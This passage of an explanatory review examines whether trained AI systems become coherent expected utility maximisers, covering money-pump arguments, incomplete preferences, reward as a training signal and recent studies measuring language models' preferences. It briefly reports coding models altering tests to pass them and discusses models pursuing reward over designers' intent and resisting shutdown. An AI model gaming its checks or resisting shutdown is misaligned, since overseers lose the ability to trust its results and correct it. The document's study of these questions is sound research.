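Falck and colleagues tested real language models from 2023 or earlier, so their results may not hold for newer ones. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had also been trained further to follow requests, a stage called instruction tuning. The researchers suggest that this may be why both did worse than the larger GPT-3 on the coins. The derivation from log loss doesn't cover instruction tuning, because the aim of that stage is no longer to predict text. Testing the same model before and after instruction tuning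 would help to separate a failure of the Bayesian argument from the effects of the further training.

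## Trained models compared with utility maximisers

The argument that networks will become Bayesian predictors applies only to networks trained to predict. For a system that makes choices, the corresponding ideal is the expected utility maximiser. Many AI safety researchers have expected capable systems to become like this ideal, however developers train them, because departing from it puts a system at a disadvantage. Critics dispute the theory behind this expectation, and recent experiments on language models only partly support it.

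### The coherence argument

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* states the basic idea that, whatever you care about, you do best by giving outcomes consistent numerical values and maximising the expected total. A system that doesn't do this wastes resources, which gives its developers, or the system itself, a reason to correct the problem. The argument matters for safety because a very competent system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would be dangerous.

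The numerical values come from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with probabilities attached, and it has four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. |
| Transitivity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. |
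| Continuity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. |
| Independence | If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero. |

An agent that meets all four conditions always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, for some utility function. Money-pump arguments are supposed to give a reason to meet the conditions, since the theorem itself gives none.

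A hypothetical agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one unit of money for each improvement. It starts with A, pays one unit to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again but is three units poorer, and after ten rounds it is 30 units poorer.

This works only if the agent doesn't look ahead. If it knows that these three offers are coming and that refusing one ends the series, it will refuse the second. Accepting would lead back to A at a cost of three units, while refusing leaves it with C, which it prefers to A, at a cost of one.

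Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore sets a stricter standard. The victim must pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which decisions it would face. Another set of offers meets this standard. The agent can pay one unit for A now or wait. If it waits, it can take B for free or wait again, and if it waits again, it can choose either C or A for free. At the last step it would choose C. Waiting at the second step would therefore get it C, so it would take B instead. At the first step it is therefore choosing between A for one unit and B for free, and it pays for A, which it could have had for free by waiting twice.

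The agent could still escape by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. But an agent that reconsiders at every step cannot protect its circular preferences just by looking ahead.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the theory excludes no behaviour at all. An agent that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history containing exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that an agent could always have a utility function that ranks its actual history highest. Even the agent in the money pump may be maximising utility, if it values paying three units to get its own property back.

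The theory therefore predicts nothing until someone limits what the utility function can refer to. The round trip from A to A is a loss if only the goods and money at the end count, but it may not be if the agent's own actions count too.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but says it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. One way to connect them is to compare the length of the utility function with the length of the behaviour. "Win at chess" is three words long and helps to predict Stockfish's moves in new positions. The twitching creature's utility function has to list every twitch, so it is as long as the record of the creature's behaviour and doesn't help to predict anything new. By this standard, it is an empirical question whether a trained system is a maximiser in any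 useful sense.

AI Impacts replies to Shah that coherence arguments still imply a pressure towards pursuing goals. For example, a purchasing program that usually looks for cheap parts but sometimes sells them back at a loss will cost its owner money. The owner will correct it to look for cheap parts more consistently, even though a consistent preference for losing money would be just as coherent.

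Training can apply the same pressure when developers reward a model only for results, such as whether its program passes a set of tests. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to choose actions for their outcomes, but it comes from how people train them, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem adds very little to it.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. People often claim that certain theorems show that any agent that cannot be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off than another available strategy. Thornley examined the cited theorems, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, Savage's and the Dutch book results, and found that none has this conclusion.

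His main counterexample is an agent whose preferences are incomplete. Someone choosing between a job in Paris and a job in Rome may have no preference between them. Adding £100 to the Paris salary improves that job, but she may still have no preference between it and the job in Rome. This is different from indifference, because if the two jobs had been exactly equal in value to her, the extra £100 would have made her prefer Paris.

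A trader could try to exploit her by offering two swaps. She would first swap the Paris job with the extra £100 for the Rome job, because she has no objection, and then swap Rome for Paris without the £100. But she can avoid the loss by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, she refuses the second swap and keeps the job in Rome.

She could also avoid this loss by swapping only when she strictly prefers what she would get. But if she began with the ordinary Paris job and could reach the better-paid one only through Rome, that rule would make her refuse the first swap and miss the £100. If she knows which offers are coming, she can instead choose an outcome that no other available outcome beats, and follow the plan that leads to it. A finite list of options always contains such an outcome if her preferences are incomplete but not circular.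 With circular preferences over A, B and C, each of the three is worse than another, so there may be no unbeaten outcome.

The problem is older than its use in debates about AI. In *Ensemble Prospectism*, Kaivanto (2016) refined a choice rule that the philosopher Caspar Hare had proposed for preferences like these, and argued that the refined rule is immune to a money pump that Martin Peterson had used against Hare's version.

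Critics reply that gaps can still leave an agent, or its designer, worse off if either can change the agent's preferences in advance. An agent with gaps resembles a committee that acts only when all its members agree. Suppose a committee of two will be offered one of two swaps, with equal probability. The first is worth 3 to one member and −1 to the other, and the second is worth −1 and 3. The committee would reject either swap. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever comes up, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. A committee that makes enough deals like this will behave as though it had a single utility function.

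Defenders of incomplete preferences answer that a designer with this much foresight could also decide to leave the gaps in the agent's preferences alone, and might have a good reason to. An agent with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one might not resist being shut down at either time. Neither side's argument shows what training will do to an agent's preferences.

### Reward and goals

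A natural guess is that a system trained by reward will have reward as its goal. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued against this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the training program adjusts the network's weights after each attempt:

change in weights = learning rate × reward × direction that makes the actions taken more likely

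Reward here is a number that sets the size and sign of the change to the network. The network need not receive it as an input or represent it. Turner claims that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded actions. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin might come to look for rubbish, or to follow people who drop it, without pursuing reward.

A button that gives the robot unlimited reward would make no difference unless the robot pressed it. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing it in each of 10,000 training attempts, there is about a 1% chance that it will ever do so during training. A robot that wants clean floors might avoid the button, much as a person may avoid a drug because she expects to enjoy it too much. AIXI would try to take control of the button, but developers don't program AIXI's formula into a network trained in this way.

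The best reply is that successful actions on every task have high reward in common. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks and the scoring program makes mistakes on ten of them. A model that tries to do what its designers intended gets full marks on 990, while one that tries to get a high score can get full marks on all 1,000. Training would slightly favour the second model if it understood how the scoring worked. A language model might learn much about the scoring from its training text.

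Turner's argument also applies less well to systems that plan explicitly. AlphaZero, for instance, searches for moves that it predicts will lead to a good game result, and its training rewards that result.

Developers have caught coding models altering the tests they were supposed to pass. This fits either view, because the model could be trying to score highly or repeating a trick that earned reward before. A better experiment would be to tell a model about a source of reward unlike any in its training and see whether the model pursues it. In either case, knowing what developers rewarded is not enough to work out what a model prefers.

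### Measuring a language model's preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the preferences of 23 language models directly. They wrote 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented the pairs in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times to calculate how often a model chose each outcome.

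They then fitted a mean utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, using this formula:

P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

The researchers compared several measures of coherence with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models with higher scores were more decisive, and their fitted utilities better predicted choices left out of the fit. They also had fewer circular preferences. If a model answered at random, about 25% of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%.

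The utility that a model appeared to give a lottery also moved closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the expected utility formula predicts. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

This is the best evidence for the maximiser model, because the researchers based their tests on the theory's conditions. But decisiveness is a poor measure of completeness when the model can answer only "A" or "B". A model with no preference between two jobs would still have to name one, and might always name the same one.

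One result also fits the ideal badly. When the researchers asked about money now or later, a hyperbolic curve described the more capable models increasingly well. On such a curve, an amount after a delay of t months is worth:

amount / (1 + kt)

If k is 0.25, $1,000 now is better than $1,200 in a month, which is worth only $960. But a year earlier, the $1,000 is worth $250 and the $1,200 about $282. An agent with these values would plan to wait for the larger sum and then change its mind when the time came, which an ideal agent with a fixed scale of value would not do. The researchers asked only about delays that began immediately, so they did not check whether the models' choices reverse in this way.

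### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the models' preferences depended on wording. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put the questions after long passages of code. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparisons between countries using a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others. The same study found that reversing the order of the answers in a survey often shifted models' responses by more than a typical difference between countries.

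GPT-4o's developers may have trained it to give neutral answers, so those answers do not prove that it values all lives equally. A more revealing test would offer a neutral option when the numbers of lives at stake are unequal. A model that valued lives equally would save ten people instead of one, whatever their nationalities. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* describes a rerun on newer models, using a method similar to Mazeika and colleagues'. Only Grok 4 Fast was roughly even-handed about both race and sex. That supports the original finding, but the rerun may have the same faults as the original because the methods are similar.

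In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for a different kind of inconsistency. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and produced seven versions of each, from worst to best. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one.

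Across 16 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, the rate at which a model chose the seven versions never fell from one to the next in only 59.5% of cases. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. The percentage of cases without a fall also didn't rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family:

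| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

"Reasoning" here means that the model works through the question before answering. It helped all three of these models, though it made GLM-4.5 less consistent.

The 59.5% figure probably exaggerates the incoherence, because a single small dip counts as a failure. If a model's true chances of choosing two neighbouring versions were 50% and 60%, 20 independent trials of each would show a dip about a fifth of the time. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by using a setting that makes repeated answers vary less. But one model without instruction tuning passed only 10.1% of the time, even though its results were very close to a steadily rising curve.

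The test is also too lenient on a model that ignores the differences between versions, because such a model would never show a dip. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, but its curves were unusually flat. The study is therefore better evidence against a simple link between size and coherence than it is evidence that models lack stable preferences.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) investigated where the inconsistencies come from. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from lists of 50 items and asked which joke was funnier, who should die in a moral dilemma, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. In the dilemmas, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

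Their tests ruled out a single ranking with the same kind of random noise on every item, even when they held the prompt and the order of the options fixed. Mazeika and colleagues' formula is more flexible, because each outcome has its own variance. But it cannot produce a true cycle either, since the outcome with the higher mean must be chosen more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent rankings. If it uses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B equally often, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Each answer comes from a coherent ranking, but the overall pattern is circular. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking.

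The number of rankings varied greatly. One was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, including the moral dilemmas, while OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five to compare city populations. City populations are a matter of fact, so the extra rankings there cannot be different systems of values, and some may describe patterns of error.

People also use language models to estimate somebody else's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single utility function fits these estimates well. For example, a model might estimate that a shopper would pay $30 for a kettle and $20 for a toaster, but would want $15, rather than $10, to swap the kettle for the toaster. The inconsistency is in the model's description of another person, so it doesn't show that the model's own preferences are incoherent.

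### Do the preferences affect other behaviour?

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the measurements on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. It used four narrower sets of outcomes: policies, and lives saved grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, so this part of the original result held up well.

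The researchers then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They set four writing tasks, such as an essay or a translation, and told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome highly in one version and low in the other. Other language models judged which piece was better without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

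Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, because urging them to make an effort produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. They also responded to some consequences. When success would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of the time against work with no stated consequence.

An expected utility maximiser should put more effort into winning something it values more. It might not if it thought the sponsor was fictional, or that extra effort wouldn't help. But disbelief in the sponsor doesn't easily explain why harmful outcomes made the work worse. More likely, the models had learned to avoid helping with harm, and their choices between "A" and "B" had little connection with how they wrote essays. This also limits what the museum fire result shows, because naming the painting you would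 save is still a way of answering a question about preferences.

### What competence implies

Most arguments about ideal agents begin with an agent that has consistent beliefs and preferences. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) began instead with an agent that is good at achieving goals, and proved that its behaviour must contain an accurate model of its environment.

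The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can observe fully. Its rules never change, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent has at least two actions. The agent receives goals such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between two such sequences. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

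The proof uses the agent's choices to measure probabilities. Imagine asking a robot to push a door 100 times and succeed if the door opens either at most 50 times or more than 50 times. It has to commit to one of these goals at the start. A competent robot commits to the more likely one. If you repeat the question with other numbers and it changes its choice at around 70, the door must open on about 70% of pushes. For a true probability P, the error in an estimate obtained in this way is at most:

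√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P at 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the limit on the error is about 24 percentage points for goals of 11 steps, 7.5 for 101 steps and 2.4 for 1,001 steps. For rare events, the error can be larger than the probability itself. At 101 steps, the estimate for an event with a 1% chance could be off by 1.5 percentage points.

Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. To turn on a light at once, an agent needs to know which switch is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on such goals reveals nothing about the probabilities.

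They also tested agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the researchers still recovered fairly accurate models from their behaviour. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that general agents cannot perform equally well on every task, and so derives a separate guarantee for each possible transition between states.

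Savage's theorem assigns beliefs to any agent that satisfies his axioms, whether or not those beliefs are true. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual probabilities and do not assume that the agent satisfies those axioms. They still use the ideal agent as a benchmark, because δ compares the real agent with the best possible one.

The theorem supports only half of the maximiser model. The agent's goals come from whoever gives it instructions, so the theorem does not show what the agent itself prefers. It also does not show that the agent uses the world model to plan, only that someone could work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment. Real environments do not meet that condition, so it is uncertain how much the theorem implies about a language model.

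### Which predictions have held

The best-supported prediction is that a single utility function can summarise a large model's answers to forced choices. It held for the original models and again for newer ones, whereas random answers would have contradicted it. More specific predictions have done less well. Chawla and colleagues found cycles in models' preferences that no single ranking allows, and offering models an outcome they preferred did not improve their work.

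The prediction that coherence grows with capability is in doubt. It held across the 23 models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, but those models differed in training as well as size, and the GPT-5.4 family did not follow the pattern. Reasoning and further training may matter more. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that language models apply Bayes' rule incorrectly but improve dramatically when trained on a Bayesian model's predictions. Developers can therefore train some of the ideal agent's properties into a model, which is different from those properties emerging on their own. *Revealed Rationality* also notes that a coherent model can still pursue the wrong objectives.

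Nobody can yet test the original prediction about systems much more capable than people. Experiments could come closer by giving models real resources to manage over long periods and letting other agents try to exploit them. Models trained this way should lose their circular preferences if the coherence argument is right, but if Thornley is right, they could learn to avoid losses and still have gaps in their preferences. To detect a gap, experimenters would need to let a model say it has no preference between two options, then slightly improve one of them. An indifferent model would then prefer the improved option, whereas a model with a gap could still have no preference.
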